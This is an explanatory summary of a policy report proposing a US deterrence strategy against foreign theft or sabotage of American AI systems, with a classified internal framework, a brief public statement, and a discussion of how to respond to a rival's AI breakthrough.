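*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI systems. A largely classified internal framework would give government departments detailed guidance. In a short public statement, the United States would tell adversaries that it would respond, without saying exactly how.

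The proposal came out of interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked it the most important priority they considered. It did not make their list of the ten most cost-effective, partly because so many departments would have to agree. Gekker and colleagues name the National Security Council, State, Treasury, Commerce, Defense and the intelligence agencies, and say that no office is currently responsible for the process. They suggest that outside researchers begin by working out which responses would be proportionate to which hostile acts, what existing law allows, and how adversaries would interpret different American positions. Departments that receive this analysis would have less reason to delay the remaining work.

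They want officials to write the internal document first and derive the public statement from it. Kennedy made his public statement on Cuba before settling the response internally. Officials could settle the response without publishing it, so the president would still be free to change it.

The framework would also have to cover how the government responds when an adversary denies responsibility. According to Gekker and colleagues, the United States can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack but finds it harder to prove this in public. The president might have to impose sanctions without being able to show allies the evidence.

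A government could use the same two-part design for a rival's lead, but it would have to change the content. Theft and sabotage are hostile acts, so a rival can avoid the threatened punishment by not committing them. If China overtook the United States through its own research, the United States could not reasonably demand that it stop. A public threat to respond to the advance itself would sound like a threat of preventive attack and might persuade Chinese leaders to hide their progress.

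The public statement could instead resemble the one President Johnson read after China's 1964 nuclear test. In it, the president could say that the United States expected the advance, stands by its commitments to allies, and will respond to hostile use of the technology. The secret part would need a measurable trigger, a standard of evidence, and a list of measures the president can order the same day, starting with those that help even if the report of a breakthrough is wrong. Officials could test a draft in a two-hour game in which current officeholders play their own roles and someone playing China can respond freely.
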